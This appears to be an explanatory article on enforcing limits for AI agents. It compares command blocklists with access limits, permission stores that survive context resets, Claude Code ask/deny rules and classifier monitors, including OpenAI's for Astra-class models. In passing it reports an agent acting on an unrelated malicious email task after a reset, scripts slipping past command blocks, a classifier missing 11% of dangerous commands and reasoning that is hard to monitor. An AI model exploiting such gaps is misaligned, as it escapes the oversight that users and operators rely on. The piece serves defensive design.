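Rules that block specific commands often fail for agents on a computer. For example, a rule that blocks the command for uploading code may not stop a script that does the same thing. Limiting what the agent can access is safer, since no command can delete email through a read-only connection.

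The fifth premise requires the operator to count the legitimate actions that the check stops. In the robot study, the check seems to have interfered little with the agents' work, since they completed more tasks with the harness than without it.

### Permissions after a reset

The harness should also keep approvals outside the conversation. It can store what the user approved, for which files and for how long, and check each new action against that list. After a context reset, the agent may have no trace of the original task, so an approval for one folder shouldn't carry over to another. Zava, who reported on the OpenAI agent that took up an unrelated malicious email task after a reset, argues for checking permissions again after resets. A list of allowed recipients, checked when the agent tries to send, would stop such an email regardless of what had happened in the context window.

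In Claude Code, an "ask" rule makes the harness request the user's permission every time a particular command is about to run, and a "deny" rule blocks the command completely. Anthropic recommends these rules over a chat message when a boundary has to last. The harness applies both before the classifier runs, and compaction doesn't affect them because they are in a settings file.

### Rules that need judgement

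The strongest reply to this argument is that software can't check many important rules. "Delete nothing until I confirm" is fairly easy to enforce because the harness can detect every deletion. But no comparable signal shows when a message breaks the rule "Don't share anything the client would consider confidential." Blocking every message that contains the client's name would stop most legitimate work and still miss a confidential detail in a message without the name.

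One compromise is to have a separate model check each action against written rules. In auto mode, an organisation can write these rules in ordinary language, such as a ban on changing production infrastructure outside the review process. The user can override some of them, but only with a specific request. Under the default rules, for example, a user who wants Claude to overwrite a repository's history must ask for that explicitly, because a request to tidy up the repository doesn't authorise it.

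This moves the rule out of the agent's prompt, but enforcing it again depends on a model's judgement. The classifier let through 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. An operator can use fixed blocks for the few actions that must never happen and a model for the rest.

OpenAI has a similar layer for what it calls Astra-class models. Several classifiers check a model's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour and automatically stop any they find. Users of ChatGPT or Codex may then have to review the action before the task continues, while a task running through the developer interface ends. OpenAI says the checks sometimes interrupt legitimate work and that monitoring can't replace a model that stays within its authorised scope by itself. It also found Astra's written reasoning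 harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Its launch announcement gives no detection rates for short or long sessions.
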